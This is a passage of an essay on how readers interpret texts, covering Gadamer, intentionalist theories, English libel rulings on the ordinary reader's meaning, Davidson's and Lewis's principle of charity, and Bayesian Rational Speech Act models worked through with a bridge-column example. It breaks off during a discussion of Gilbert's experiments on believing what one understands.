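The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer thought that readers can't entirely keep their own views out of interpretation. In *Truth and Method* (1960), he argues that understanding a text means, first of all, understanding its subject. Someone who reads a letter from a friend normally takes the news in it as true and sees events as the friend saw them. The reader starts to treat something in the letter as the friend's opinion, and to wonder how the friend came to hold it, only if it seems impossible.

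This resembles Millikan's claim that hearers normally learn about the weather and not about the speaker, but Gadamer adds an argument. He thinks we understand a statement only when we understand the question it answers, and that we can't understand a question without asking it ourselves. So a reader of the bridge column has to consider what might make a bridge worth its cost, such as shorter journeys or lives saved because ambulances no longer wait for a ferry. Someone with no view about such things could repeat the columnist's sentence but would hardly understand it. Gadamer describes the result of successful reading as a fusion of the reader's outlook, or "horizon", with that of the text.

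Hirsch replied that readers can't fuse two outlooks unless they have already grasped the one that isn't theirs, and Gadamer thinks they can't grasp it. He added that Gadamer leaves us no way to say that one reading is right and another wrong. Some readers claim to understand a text better than its author did. Hirsch said that they understand the subject better, which doesn't change what the author meant.

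Gadamer's defenders can reply that Hirsch assumes the point at issue, that readers can grasp an author's outlook before drawing on their own. For example, a mathematician who meets an obscure step in an old proof uses her own judgment of what would validly follow at that point to work out what the author meant. A historian who knew no mathematics couldn't do this, however many of the author's letters he read.

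But she may also discover that the step is a mistake and be able to say exactly what the mistake is. She then knows what the author claimed and that it is false. Gadamer's argument therefore shows that readers need beliefs about a subject to interpret a text about it, but not that their interpretation has to agree with those beliefs. His own account of the letter allows for a reader who stops agreeing. How far readers *should* rely on their own beliefs, as the principle of charity recommends, is a separate question.

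### Whether words can mean anything without an author

In "Against Theory" (1982), Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels argued that it is a mistake to ask whether the author's intention fixes a text's meaning, because the meaning and the intention are the same thing. They imagine someone walking along a beach who sees a wave recede and leave what looks like a poem in the sand. On their view, it is a poem if the walker decides that some spirit of the sea wrote it, but if the walker decides that the marks are an accident, they only resemble words.

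Hobbs, who was studying how computers could interpret language, had the opposite intuition. He thought the marks must be words, since otherwise nobody would find them remarkable. He didn't put much weight on anyone's intuitions about such an unlikely event, though, and offered three more ordinary cases:

- **A misprint.** A *New York Times* writer meant to say that the Pioneer 10 spacecraft carried a message in the form of a plaque. The paper printed "plague". Readers enjoy the result because they understand it, and what they understand is not what the writer intended.
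- **A pocket calculator.** Hobbs types 1129.35 − 959.47 and reads 169.88. He might copy the answer onto his tax return and become legally responsible for it, though nobody ever intended to tell him that number.
- **Japanese linked verse.** Several poets take turns to add a stanza, and each new stanza can force a new reading of the one before, changing its place, its people or even the senses of its words. A typical stanza has one meaning that its author intended and another that the next poet gave it.

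The misprint is the most convincing of the three examples. The calculator is less convincing than it looks, because its designers intended it to display the right answer to any subtraction someone typed, and that general intention covers Hobbs's sum even though none of them thought of it. The linked verse does separate a stanza's meaning from its author's intention, but the next poet still intends the second meaning.

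Knapp and Michaels could fall back on a weaker claim, that readers of the misprint have to *imagine* someone who meant "plague". Hobbs calls this trivial because "intentional" would then just mean "interpretable". But the claim doesn't seem trivial, since whether readers always imagine an author is a question of fact, and the answer could easily be no. People who check their change with a calculator, for example, don't seem to imagine anybody.

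Hobbs's own account is more useful than his counterexamples. He treats interpretation as a function with two inputs:

F(K, T) = I

An interpretation I is the result of applying a procedure of interpretation F to a text T, given a set of beliefs K. Asking what a text means is therefore an incomplete question unless K is specified. Critics who say that a text can mean anything have noticed that K varies, while critics who say that it has one meaning have assumed a particular K without mentioning it.

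Hobbs's example is a line from Shakespeare's sonnet 68, "Thus is his cheek the map of days outworn". He first pictured an old man whose wrinkles were like the roads on a map. He then learned from the footnotes that "map" meant symbol and "days outworn" meant ancient times, so the line describes classical beauty. The footnotes changed K by supplying beliefs that Shakespeare expected his readers to have, and this changed I without Hobbs having to change what he thought about old men's faces.

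The beliefs in K don't have to be the reader's own. They may be the author's or those of an imaginary ideal reader, and we can switch between such sets fairly easily. Hobbs says we are only "prisoners of what we can imagine someone believing". This answers Gadamer better than Hirsch does, because it admits that interpretation always draws on beliefs about the subject and denies only that they must be the reader's own. Gadamer could still object that readers must rely at least partly on their own beliefs to work out what Elizabethans believed.

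A reader also cannot make a text mean whatever they like by choosing K freely. Hobbs imagines the dictionary someone would need to read *Paradise Lost* as *Hamlet*. "Of" would have to mean "who's", then "unfold" a few words later, and by the end each rule would be nearly as long as *Paradise Lost*.

He also reports that in the conversations he analysed, hearers ignored the speaker's plan "astonishingly often". A doctor, for example, fits the details of a patient's story to a diagnosis. A spy who hears a technician let slip a useful fact doesn't care why the technician mentioned it. To predict what such a listener will take away, we need to know the listener's interests and beliefs about the world, and a record of what the speaker meant adds little.

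### What a reader's hypothesis is about

Philosophers who still think that intentions matter disagree about whose intentions matter and what evidence counts. *Actual intentionalists* such as Hirsch hold that a reader's hypothesis is about the person who wrote the text, and is correct if that person meant what the reader supposes. Moderate intentionalists add that the words must be able to convey the intention, so a writer can't make "plague" mean "plaque" just by wanting to.

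*Hypothetical intentionalists*, of whom Jerrold Levinson is the best known, hold that a work's meaning is determined by the best hypothesis about what the author intended, not by the actual intention. An ideal reader would form this hypothesis from the text, the author's earlier work and public facts about the author and the period, without using private evidence such as a diary. Even if a diary later proves the hypothesis false, the hypothesis still determines the work's meaning. Levinson does let authors decide what kind of thing they have made, such as whether a text is a poem or a shopping list.

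Critics find it strange to keep a hypothesis about someone's intention after learning that it is wrong, however well reasoned it was. Defenders of Levinson's view can answer that literature is a practice with its own rules, in which authors offer a work to the public and accept the best reading the public can give it. That is plausible for novels, but less so for a note about when to feed the cat.

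The critic Wayne Booth offered a third possibility in *The Rhetoric of Fiction* (1961). His *implied author* is the version of the author that readers infer from the work itself, and it can differ from both the narrator and the real author. In *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck thinks he is wicked for helping a man escape from slavery, but the reader sees that the implied author admires him for it. This reading doesn't depend on whether Mark Twain himself was admirable when he wrote the chapter.

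The three views differ on sarcasm that no reader could detect. Suppose the columnist meant "The new bridge was money well spent" sarcastically but revealed this only in a diary.

| View | What the reader's hypothesis is about | What makes it correct | What the column means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual intentionalism | the columnist's intention | the columnist had it | the bridge was a waste (moderates would say the attempt failed) |
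| Hypothetical intentionalism | the columnist's intention, judged on public evidence | an ideal reader would reach the same hypothesis | the bridge was worth it |
| Implied author | the author whom the text suggests | it fits the whole text best | the bridge was worth it |

Booth's idea is particularly helpful with lies and ghostwriters. An aide who dislikes the bridge may write the mayor's speech praising it. The implied author of the speech admires the bridge. A listener can recognise this while thinking that the aide doesn't, that the mayor is only being polite, and that the bridge is an eyesore. None of the three views requires the listener to agree with the speech before understanding it.

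### The ordinary reader in an English libel case

Patterson (1990), in *Intention*, compares Wimsatt and Beardsley to the judges of the court of Star Chamber, who in 1634 had William Prynne's ears cropped for writing a book against stage plays. She writes that the two critics, like the judges, treated a published text as public property. In libel cases, English courts still decide what a text means without asking its author.

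In *Panagiotis Koutsogiannis v The Random House Group Ltd*, the judge Nicklin (2019) collected the rules in a list that other judges now routinely quote. The court looks for the single meaning that a hypothetical reasonable reader would take from the words. This reader can read between the lines and is neither naive nor "avid for scandal". The publisher's intention is irrelevant, and the court may not hear any evidence about the meaning beyond the publication itself. Nicklin accepts that the exercise is artificial, since real readers may understand the same words differently.

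The case concerned *The Spider Network*, a book by the journalist David Enrich about traders who manipulated Libor, a benchmark interest rate. One banker, who appears on 9 of its roughly 440 pages, complained that the book meant he had taken part in a dishonest and criminal conspiracy. The publisher answered that it meant only that he was one of many people who tried to nudge the rate to suit their own or their employers' trades. The judge, who was deciding what the book meant and not whether it was true, largely adopted the publisher's version, adding that the conduct could have harmed a very large number of people.

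In *Libel, Tinkler, Koutsogiannis and Sheikh*, Henshilwood (2019), whose law firm acted for the publisher, quotes the most relevant part of the judge's reasoning, in which he imagined a book group discussing *The Spider Network*. Its members might all understand the book and still disagree about who the criminals were, depending on their own morals. The judge said that those disagreements are not rival meanings from which a court picks the correct one, and that the law must not "absorb these subjective reactions" into the meaning. He had made the same point in a 2018 case about a company's announcement that criticised one of its directors. A reader might well think the director's behaviour selfish, but that would be the reader's personal judgement, because the company had neither stated nor implied it.

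The courts reject the author's authority over meaning, but they still distinguish what a text means from what a reader concludes and from the dictionary definitions of its words. *Stocker v Stocker* (Kerr, 2019) concerned a Facebook post in which a woman wrote of her former husband, "He tried to strangle me." The trial judge had relied on dictionary definitions, but the UK Supreme Court held that ordinary readers would have taken her to mean that he grasped her by the throat, not that he tried to kill her (JUSTICE, *Stocker (Appellant) v Stocker (Respondent)*). In its summary, the court noted that people scroll through Facebook quickly and react to posts in an impressionistic way.

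The distinction can be very fine in practice. Henshilwood also describes a case about a newspaper article on a member of the House of Lords who had allegedly associated with extremists. The judge did not decide whether any of it was true, but held that the article meant there were strong grounds to suspect the peer of secretly sharing the extremists' views. Some readers might go on to conclude that he did share them, but the judge said "that would be their own conclusion". Probably few readers would notice when they went from understanding the article to drawing that conclusion.

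Courts also interpret claims that a publisher reports from someone else. Collins Rice (2026), in *Stephen Belafonte v News Group Newspapers Limited*, interpreted a short article in *The Sun* that relayed a celebrity's allegations about her former husband. Newspapers can't escape liability merely by attributing an allegation to a source. The test is whether the context signals to readers that the paper is adopting the allegation or distancing itself from it. By that test, a columnist who quotes the mayor's praise of the bridge with obvious approval has praised the bridge, though a coder following the codebook for online ideology would attribute the praise only to the mayor.

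The judge read the article once, quickly, and noted her first impressions before looking at any of the case papers. She reasoned that a reader of *The Sun* would absorb such an item in seconds and move on. Griffiths (2026), in *CJ Jones Solicitors LLP v John Sapsford*, also carefully considered what readers knew. A client had sent a series of emails calling his solicitors' charges "fraudulent", and the judge interpreted the first email without the others because its recipients could not yet have seen them. In Hobbs's terms, both judges were trying to find the right K.

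*Allen v Times Newspapers Ltd* describes a decision about meaning as a somewhat unusual kind of finding of fact. For one thing, nobody may call actual readers as witnesses. Judges test their own impressions against counsel's arguments and their idea of an ordinary person, and they may be wrong about how *Sun* readers read. The cases are good evidence that people can define and use a standard of meaning that leaves out both the author's intention and the reader's opinion, but not that ordinary readers distinguish between these things.

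The author isn't entirely irrelevant, either. Nicklin remarked that he couldn't tell from *The Spider Network* whether Enrich felt any sympathy for the trader at the centre of the story, but that Enrich's contempt for the banks' senior executives was clear. He was inferring an author's attitudes from the book alone, much as Booth's readers do. The writer's actual state of mind matters later in a libel case, because under the Defamation Act 2013 the defence of honest opinion fails if the writer didn't hold the opinion.

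### Whether the distinction depends on the author's authority

Suppose the columnist has written only satire for ten years but now sincerely praises the bridge. A regular reader who thinks the bridge a waste takes the column as another joke. An actual intentionalist has to say that the reader has misread it. A hypothetical intentionalist may say that the reader is right and the columnist has miscalculated, since all the public evidence points to satire. A court would ask what an ordinary reader of that newspaper would have made of it. These views differ on whether the reader has misread the column, but on each of them the reader's belief that the column is a joke is distinct from the reader's low opinion of the bridge.

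A researcher who rejects the author's authority must therefore compare the inferred meaning with a different standard and collect different evidence. An actual intentionalist needs to question the columnist. A hypothetical intentionalist needs well-informed readers who know the columnist's earlier work, and someone who prefers the courts' standard needs typical readers of the newspaper. None of them can treat a reader's agreement with the column as evidence that the reader understood it.

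A critic could remove the distinction altogether only by holding that a text means whatever it leads each reader to believe about its subject. A reader who rejected the bridge column would then have to say that it *means* the bridge was a waste of money. Even critics who give readers great power over meaning do not go nearly that far. Stanley Fish, one of Hobbs's main targets, attributes meanings to "interpretive communities" whose members share ways of reading. A community of satire lovers might make the column a joke, but its members could still disagree about the bridge.

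Tobin (2008), in *Literary Joint Attention*, rejects theories that separate meaning from intention and treats literature, like conversation, as something people do together. She argues that scholarly editors who have tried to work without appealing to the author's intentions run into difficulty because many of the people who produce and read books rely on ideas about those intentions. If she is right, a researcher who only wants to describe what readers do still has to record what they think the author intended, even if the researcher considers the intention irrelevant to the text's meaning, because readers' beliefs about it help explain how they read.

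## Charity and probability: using one's own beliefs to work out what an author means

Gadamer argued that readers need beliefs about a subject to interpret a text about it, and Hobbs pointed out that these can be somebody else's beliefs. But readers still have to decide what the other person believes, and they can only start from their own beliefs about the world, people in general and this author. So a reader who thinks the bridge was a waste of money has to decide how much weight to give that opinion when working out what the columnist thinks.

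### Why interpreters can't leave out their own beliefs

Suppose a letter to the newspaper complains that the new bridge has "decimated" the ferry trade. Some people use the word to mean "destroyed", and others insist that it means "reduced by a tenth". A reader who has seen the ferries running empty will take it to mean "destroyed", because the letter writer has presumably seen them too. The reader has used a belief about the ferries to work out what the writer means.

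The philosopher W. V. Quine compared this to translating an unknown language without a dictionary, which he called *radical translation*. We normally assume that our neighbours mean what we would mean by the same words. But in a passage quoted in *A New Approach to Charity*, Quine allows us to drop this assumption if doing so makes a neighbour's message "less absurd". He adds that reinterpreting a neighbour differs from ordinary radical translation only in being wilful, since we could have kept taking the words at face value.

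Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could begin knowing only which sentences a speaker holds true. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, this interpreter seems to face a circle. The interpreter could work out what "decimated" means in the letter from what its writer believes about the ferries, or work out the belief from the meaning, but knows neither. Davidson's solution was for the interpreter to assume that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true, as far as the interpreter can tell, and look for meanings that fit. He thought nobody could interpret a speaker without this principle of charity.

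Davidson's argument concerns a speaker's beliefs as a whole, so it does not require the reader to assume that the columnist agrees with them that the bridge was a waste. The reader and the columnist can disagree about whether the bridge was worth the money only because they agree that there is a bridge, that it cost a lot and that people drive across it. If the reader thought the columnist was wrong about all of that too, it would be hard to say that the column was about a bridge.

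The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* also distinguishes charity as coherence from charity as correspondence. Roughly, coherence means finding a speaker's beliefs consistent with one another, and correspondence means finding them largely true. If the columnist has campaigned for the bridge for years, coherence gives even a reader who thinks this week's praise is wrong a reason not to read it as a joke.

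### What we would have believed in the author's place

Charity works badly when an author had a good excuse for being wrong. Suppose the columnist wrote on Monday that the bridge was perfectly safe, and an inspector found a crack in it on Tuesday. To interpret the columnist's belief as true, a reader on Wednesday would have to look for some special sense of "safe". It is more sensible to conclude that the columnist meant "safe" in the ordinary sense and was wrong, as the reader would have been on Monday.

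In *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973), Richard Grandy proposed a *principle of humanity*, under which an interpreter should attribute to a speaker the beliefs and desires that the interpreter would expect to have in the speaker's circumstances.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, reached a similar view. He imagined that we want to know what a man called Karl believes, desires and means, and that we start with nothing but the physical facts about him. Lewis proposed six constraints on the answer:

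- *Charity*: Karl believes and desires what, in our opinion, he ought to.
- *Rationalization*: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- *Truthfulness*: his beliefs and desires include those of someone who takes part in a convention of speaking his language truthfully.
- *Generativity*: a finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
- *Manifestation*: the things he is disposed to say normally show what he believes.
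- *Triangle*: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

On a crude version of Charity, Karl believes whatever we believe, so far as the other constraints allow. Lewis considers the objection that this relies only on our own opinion, and asks whether we should go by an opinion we don't hold. He then improves the principle by requiring a common method of reasoning that would lead roughly to our beliefs from our evidence, and roughly to Karl's beliefs from his. We should therefore attribute to Karl the mistakes we would have made with his evidence and training. The match is only rough because training can change the method itself. For example, Karl may never have learned to beware of hasty generalisations.

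Under the improved principle, the reader uses their own beliefs as a standard of reasoning. They can ask, "What would I think of the bridge if I lived on the far bank, had waited for the ferry every morning for twenty years, and had never seen the accounts?" They may decide that they would think it was worth the money. The reader has then used their own judgement to attribute to the columnist a belief that the reader rejects.

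The crude version also conflicts with Manifestation here. Charity favours interpreting the columnist as thinking the bridge is a waste, while Manifestation favours interpreting the columnist as believing what the column says, unless there is a special reason for deception or secrecy. Lewis accepts that sometimes no interpretation satisfies every constraint perfectly and that people can balance the constraints differently. He wanted to know how the physical facts determine what Karl means, not how people read newspapers, and he imagined an interpreter who knew all of those facts. Readers know very little about most columnists, so they have to weigh these considerations under uncertainty.

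### A listener who reasons about a speaker

*Bayes' rule* describes how to do such weighing. The probability of a hypothesis after some new evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand (the *prior*) multiplied by the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true (the *likelihood*). Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, applied the rule to a game in which a speaker uses one word to pick out one of several objects. The listener calculates the probability that the speaker means object r, given the word w:

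P(r | w) = P(w | r) P(r) / Σ P(w | r′) P(r′)

The sum runs over all the objects r′ in view. To obtain the likelihood P(w | r), Frank and Goodman assumed that speakers prefer specific words. If |w| is the number of objects that a word fits, then

P(w | r) = (1/|w|) / Σ (1/|w′|)

where the sum runs over all the words w′ that fit the intended object.

*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) works through an example with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker who means the blue circle can say "blue", which fits two objects, or "circle", which fits only one, so says "blue" with probability 1/3. A speaker who means the blue square can say "blue" or "square", which each fit two objects, so says "blue" with probability 1/2. If the speaker is equally likely to mean any of the objects, a listener who hears "blue" should give the blue square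 a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4, because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

Frank and Goodman tested the model by asking people to place bets. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. A second group bet on which object a speaker meant, knowing only that the speaker had used an unfamiliar word. Their bets measured the prior. A third group also bet on the object, but knew the word. The second and third groups' bets were only weakly correlated (0.19), but the measured prior multiplied by the model's likelihood had a correlation of 0.99 with the third group's bets. Part of that correlation comes from easy cases in which the model predicts 0 or 100. Without them, the correlation was 0.87.

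The prior in this game is about the speaker, because it measures how likely the speaker is to refer to each object. Nobody has to decide whether a blue square is true. That changed when researchers extended the approach to statements about the world, now generally known as the *Rational Speech Act* framework. In the version that Goodman and Frank (2016) present in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, a listener hears an utterance u and infers a state of the world w:

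Literal listener: L₀(w | u) ∝ T(u, w) P(w)

Speaker: S(u | w) ∝ exp(α log L₀(w | u))

Pragmatic listener: L₁(w | u) ∝ S(u | w) P(w)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and T(u, w) is 1 if u is true in state w and 0 if it is false. The literal listener believes what the words say. The speaker prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the actual state, and α measures how strong this preference is. The pragmatic listener infers from the words which state would have led the speaker to choose them.

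The same P(w) appears in the first and third lines. It stands for both what the listener believes beforehand and what the speaker thinks the listener believes. Cremers, Wilcox and Spector (2022), in *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework*, describe it as the listener's information state, "known to the speaker". Because the speaker in this version knows the actual state, P(w) is also the listener's estimate of how likely the speaker is to have w in mind. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020) uses a model that also assumes shared priors, but concedes that people violate this assumption most of the time in real life.

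The simplest model can't represent a reader who understands the bridge column and disagrees with it, or a columnist who is being ironic. Suppose the only two possibilities are that the bridge was worth the money and that it wasn't. The speaker in the model says "The new bridge was money well spent" only if the bridge was worth the money. So a listener who hears the sentence becomes certain that it was, even if they were 99% sure of the opposite beforehand.

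*Assertion and Belief* (2026) loosens this by replacing the requirement of literal truth in the speaker's rule with a norm about what people in a given state may say. If the norm lets people assert whatever they believe, a columnist with a false belief about the bridge can praise it.

### Speakers who know less or assume something else

Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, separated what the speaker knows from what is true. In one of their examples, Laura has received three letters of a kind that almost always contains a cheque. She says by phone that she has opened two of them and that "some of the letters have checks inside". If she had opened all three, "some" would suggest that at least one had no cheque, since otherwise she would have said "all". But she has opened only two, so she may have said "some" because she doesn't know about the third.

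Their listener infers the state s from the utterance u and from the speaker's access a, which is the number of letters that she has opened:

L(s | u, a) ∝ S(u | s, a) P(s)

S(u | s, a) = Σ S(u | o, a) P(o | a, s)

Here o is what Laura saw in the letters she opened. The listener doesn't know what she saw, so the sum covers every possible o. P(s) is still the listener's own prior, but Laura now chooses her words based on what she saw.

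Goodman and Stuhlmüller asked 50 people to divide $100 between the possible numbers of cheques. When the speaker had looked at all three objects, people bet less on three than on two. When the speaker had looked at only one or two, this difference disappeared. Another 50 people read statements with number words. When Laura had opened two letters and said that one contained a cheque, they bet more on one cheque in total than on three. They did not bet reliably more on one than on two, which makes sense because the unopened letter might contain another cheque. The model's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the average bets in the two experiments.

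These figures leave out people who didn't have the expected beliefs about the speaker's knowledge. When the speaker had looked at only two of the three objects, people still bet about $35 on average that the speaker knew about all three. Perhaps they thought Laura had found out about the third some other way. The fit was almost as good (0.95) when Goodman and Stuhlmüller included everybody and used each person's own answers. *Modeling pragmatic inference*, a textbook chapter, goes further and studies how the utterance itself can change a listener's view of what the speaker knows.

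In this model, Laura can lack information, but she can't be wrong about a letter she has opened. A columnist can read the same accounts as the reader and still draw a different conclusion, because the two disagree about how much a shorter journey is worth.

Cremers and colleagues discuss a model by Judith Degen and others that comes closer to a difference in outlook. Someone throws marbles into a lake and reports that some of them sank. We expect marbles to sink together or not at all, and the simplest model therefore gives too high a probability to their all having sunk, compared with what people actually conclude. In Degen's model, the listener considers whether the speaker is assuming something odd, such as marbles made of different materials. It fits people's answers well, but only if they give the odd assumption about even odds. Cremers and colleagues doubt that people would do this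 and yet ignore the possibility when they report their expectations about marbles. They describe a variant in which the listener keeps their own prior:

L(w | u) ∝ P(w) Σ S(u | w, b) P(b)

P(w) now describes only what the listener believes about marbles, and P(b) describes what the listener thinks the speaker takes for granted. The speaker still knows how many marbles sank, so we need one more step to describe an author who may be wrong.

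### The bridge column in numbers

Goodman and Frank describe a listener who infers the state of the world and the type of speaker at the same time:

L(w, s | u) ∝ S(u | w, s) P(s) P(w)

This helps explain exaggeration. When a friend says a kettle cost a thousand dollars, the listener knows that kettles rarely cost that much, and concludes that the friend is complaining about the price. A related model covers irony.

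For the bridge column, the "type" of speaker we need is what the columnist believes. This can depend on the facts, since people are somewhat more likely to believe things that are true. Let p be the claim that the bridge was worth it, B the claim that the columnist believes p, and u the sentence "The new bridge was money well spent". The following numbers are invented:

- P(p) = 0.1. The reader thinks the bridge was probably a waste.
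- P(B | p) = 0.6 and P(B | not p) = 0.4. The reader expects the columnist to judge bridges a little better than a coin toss would.
- P(u | B) = 0.4. A columnist who believes p is quite likely to write the sentence.
- P(u | not B) = 0.02. A columnist who doesn't believe p occasionally writes it ironically.

Assume also that the columnist doesn't lie, although a vigilant reader would consider it, and that the facts affect the sentence only through what the columnist believes. Before reading the column, the reader should expect the columnist to approve of the bridge with probability

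P(B) = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42

The overall probability of the sentence is

P(u) = 0.4 × 0.42 + 0.02 × 0.58 = 0.1796

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the columnist believes what the sentence says is

P(B | u) = (0.4 × 0.42) / 0.1796 ≈ 0.94

For the reader's own opinion, we need the probability of the sentence if the bridge was in fact worth it, which is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.248. Then

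P(p | u) = (0.248 × 0.1) / 0.1796 ≈ 0.14

So the reader should be 94% sure that the columnist is sincere and only 14% sure that the columnist is right. The most likely combination by far, at 80%, is that the bridge was a waste and the columnist sincerely thinks otherwise. The column moves the reader's opinion by four percentage points, because this columnist isn't a good judge of bridges. If the reader thought the columnist would reach the right answer 95% of the time, the same sentence would raise P(p) from 0.1 to 0.52.

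The reader's opinion about the bridge affects the first result, as Lewis's improved charity recommends. It does so through P(B | p) and P(B | not p), which describe how well the columnist's beliefs follow the facts. The effect is small with these numbers, because P(B) must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and P(B | u) between 0.93 and 0.97, whatever the reader thinks of the bridge.

### Putting the reader's opinion in the author's place

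Now suppose the reader skips the question of what this columnist is likely to think, and uses their own credence in p as the prior for B. The calculation becomes

P(B | u) = (0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9) ≈ 0.69

The reader still thinks the columnist is probably sincere, but with much less confidence than the evidence justifies. The error grows quickly as the reader becomes surer that the bridge was a waste. If the reader's credence that it was not a waste is 0.01, the shortcut gives a probability of 0.17 that the columnist is sincere, while the correct answer is 0.93. The reader will then class a sincere columnist as ironic.

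| Reader's credence in p before reading | Reader's credence in p afterwards | Probability that the columnist believes p | The same probability by the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

With these numbers, a reader who takes the shortcut reads a statement of p as ironic once their credence in p falls below 1 in 21, or a little under 5%. Many people are that sure about political questions. Such a reader also misses disagreement, because they mistake every sincere opponent who writes a short sentence for an ally being ironic.

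An engineer can make a similar mistake by building a model that uses one variable for both what the author thinks and what the reader thinks. For the reader who starts at 0.1, this model gives 0.69 for both. The correct values are 0.94 for the columnist's sincerity and 0.14 for the reader's new opinion of the bridge. The model would therefore predict that the column persuades this reader, when it barely changes the reader's opinion.

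Readers have a better reason to consult their own opinions. A reader who knows nothing about the columnist might treat their own opinion as a sample of one from the public. Suppose the reader starts by treating every approval rate for the bridge as equally likely, then counts their own disapproval as a single observation. The probability that the next person approves falls from 1/2 to 1/3. With 1/3 as the prior for B, P(B | u) is 0.91, so even a reader who knows only their own opinion should conclude that the columnist means it.

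### When the shortcut does little harm

The shortcut is exactly right if the author is bound to know the truth. Then P(B | p) is 1 and P(B | not p) is 0, so P(B) equals P(p). A highways department notice that the bridge will be closed on Sunday is close to this case. A reader who has just heard an announcement that the closure is off can reasonably suspect that the notice doesn't mean what it seems to.

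The shortcut also works fairly well if the author and the reader share information and outlook. Suppose two councillors have read the same accounts, care about the same things and have complained about the bridge together for years. When one says the bridge was money well spent, the other is right to take this as a joke. The shortcut is still only approximate. If both councillors give p a probability of 0.1, neither believes it, so the prior for B should be even lower than 0.1. The approximation is best when both are nearly certain about p.

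This may be why a single prior has worked so well in experiments with coloured shapes, where everyone can see the same objects. It is also a reasonable simplification for some practical systems. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) uses a single prior to model how people interpret brief alerts during a time-critical task, and notes that listeners with different priors can interpret the same ambiguous alert differently. *PleaSQLarify* (2026), which concerns database questions asked in ordinary language, observes that speakers and listeners who share common ground have well-aligned priors. When an utterance is unclear, they can also add detail step by step until they understand each other, but newspaper readers usually can't ask a columnist to explain further.

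Any prior matters less when the text is long or explicit. In the bridge example, the sentence is 20 times as likely from a columnist who believes p as from one who doesn't, but the reader's 99% certainty that the bridge was a waste outweighs that evidence. If the column instead ran to three thousand words, with toll figures, and were 4,000 times as likely from a believer, the same reader would put the probability that the columnist believes p at 0.98, even using the shortcut. So the shortcut does worst when the text is short, the reader is opinionated and the author has different information or values, as with many political posts on social media.

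The remedy is a prior about the author. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, call this the *message prior*, meaning how likely a particular partner is to mean a particular thing. In their model it depends on who the partner is and on how much the partner seems to know:

P(m) = Λ P_typ(m) + (1 − Λ) Uniform(m)

P_typ(m) covers the messages m that are typical of a knowledgeable person with this identity, and Λ is the listener's confidence that the partner will keep to them. For example, a remark that makes no medical sense is more surprising from an experienced physician than from a first-year student, because the listener gives the physician a higher Λ.

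Such a prior can still legitimately include general knowledge. When people hear "the mother gave the candle the daughter", they often conclude that the speaker left out "to", since a mother is more likely to give a candle to her daughter than to give her daughter to a candle. They do so more often if the speaker has a strong foreign accent, presumably because they expect more slips. In each case they use what they know about the world to estimate what somebody is likely to say. Wu and Cai's equations predict which message the listener will choose, but they have no term for whether the listener then believes it, so predicting persuasion requires adding one.

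A columnist's earlier writing is usually the best evidence for the message prior. Suppose the author is a satirist who has attacked the bridge for years, so that P(B) is only 0.05 whatever the facts, and who writes ironic praise often enough to make P(u | not B) 0.1. The probability that "The new bridge was money well spent" is sincere is then about 0.17. A reader who is 90% sure that the bridge was worth it, and uses that as the prior for B, will get 0.97 and mistake the irony for sincere praise.

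## Experiments on whether readers can understand a claim without believing it

The reader who began 90% sure that the bridge was a waste understood the columnist's claim and was still 86% sure afterwards. But Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, suspected that people can't understand a claim without believing it for a moment, and that disbelieving it takes a second step, which a distraction can prevent. If so, someone who reads the bridge column while minding a toddler might come away approving of the bridge.

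### The Cartesian and Spinozan models

Gilbert and colleagues contrasted two models, which they named after the seventeenth-century philosophers René Descartes and Baruch Spinoza. In the *Cartesian model*, people first understand a claim without taking any view of it, and then judge it true or false. In the *Spinozan model*, people believe a claim as part of understanding it. They may then check the claim and "unaccept" it if it turns out to be false.

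They compare the mind to a library that holds mostly factual books and a few novels. A Cartesian librarian reads each new book, then puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on non-fiction. A Spinozan librarian tags only the fiction, which saves a lot of work but makes a new novel look like a factual book until somebody reads it. If nobody interrupts them, both librarians sort the books correctly. To tell them apart, we would have to stop them from reading a new novel and then ask what it is. The Cartesian librarian would say it was too early to know, while the Spinozan librarian would call it non-fiction.

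On the Spinozan model, a reader can still end up rejecting the columnist's claim, but can't understand it without believing it at least briefly.

### Interrupting people who have just learned that a claim is false

In Gilbert and colleagues' first experiment, 35 students read sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor", which supposedly translated words from Hopi, a Native American language. The words were nonsense, so the students couldn't use prior knowledge to judge whether the sentences were true. After most sentences, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. Sometimes a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. At the end they answered questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?"

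| | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True sentences correctly called true | 55% | 58% |
| False sentences correctly called false | 55% | 35% |
| True sentences called false | 22% | 17% |
| False sentences called true | 21% | 33% |

The Cartesian model predicts that an interruption will disturb memory for both labels. Interruptions disturbed memory only for "false", as the Spinozan model predicts. The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, though, because each student saw only two interrupted false sentences, and the rise from 21% to 33% fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067).

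The second experiment tested whether a warning helps. Twenty students watched videos of smiling men, some of whom were supposedly happy while others were sad and smiling on request. Interruption reduced correct answers about the false smiles from 65% to 35%, but hardly changed those about the true smiles (60% and 65%). It made no difference whether the students learned that a smile was false before or after they saw it.

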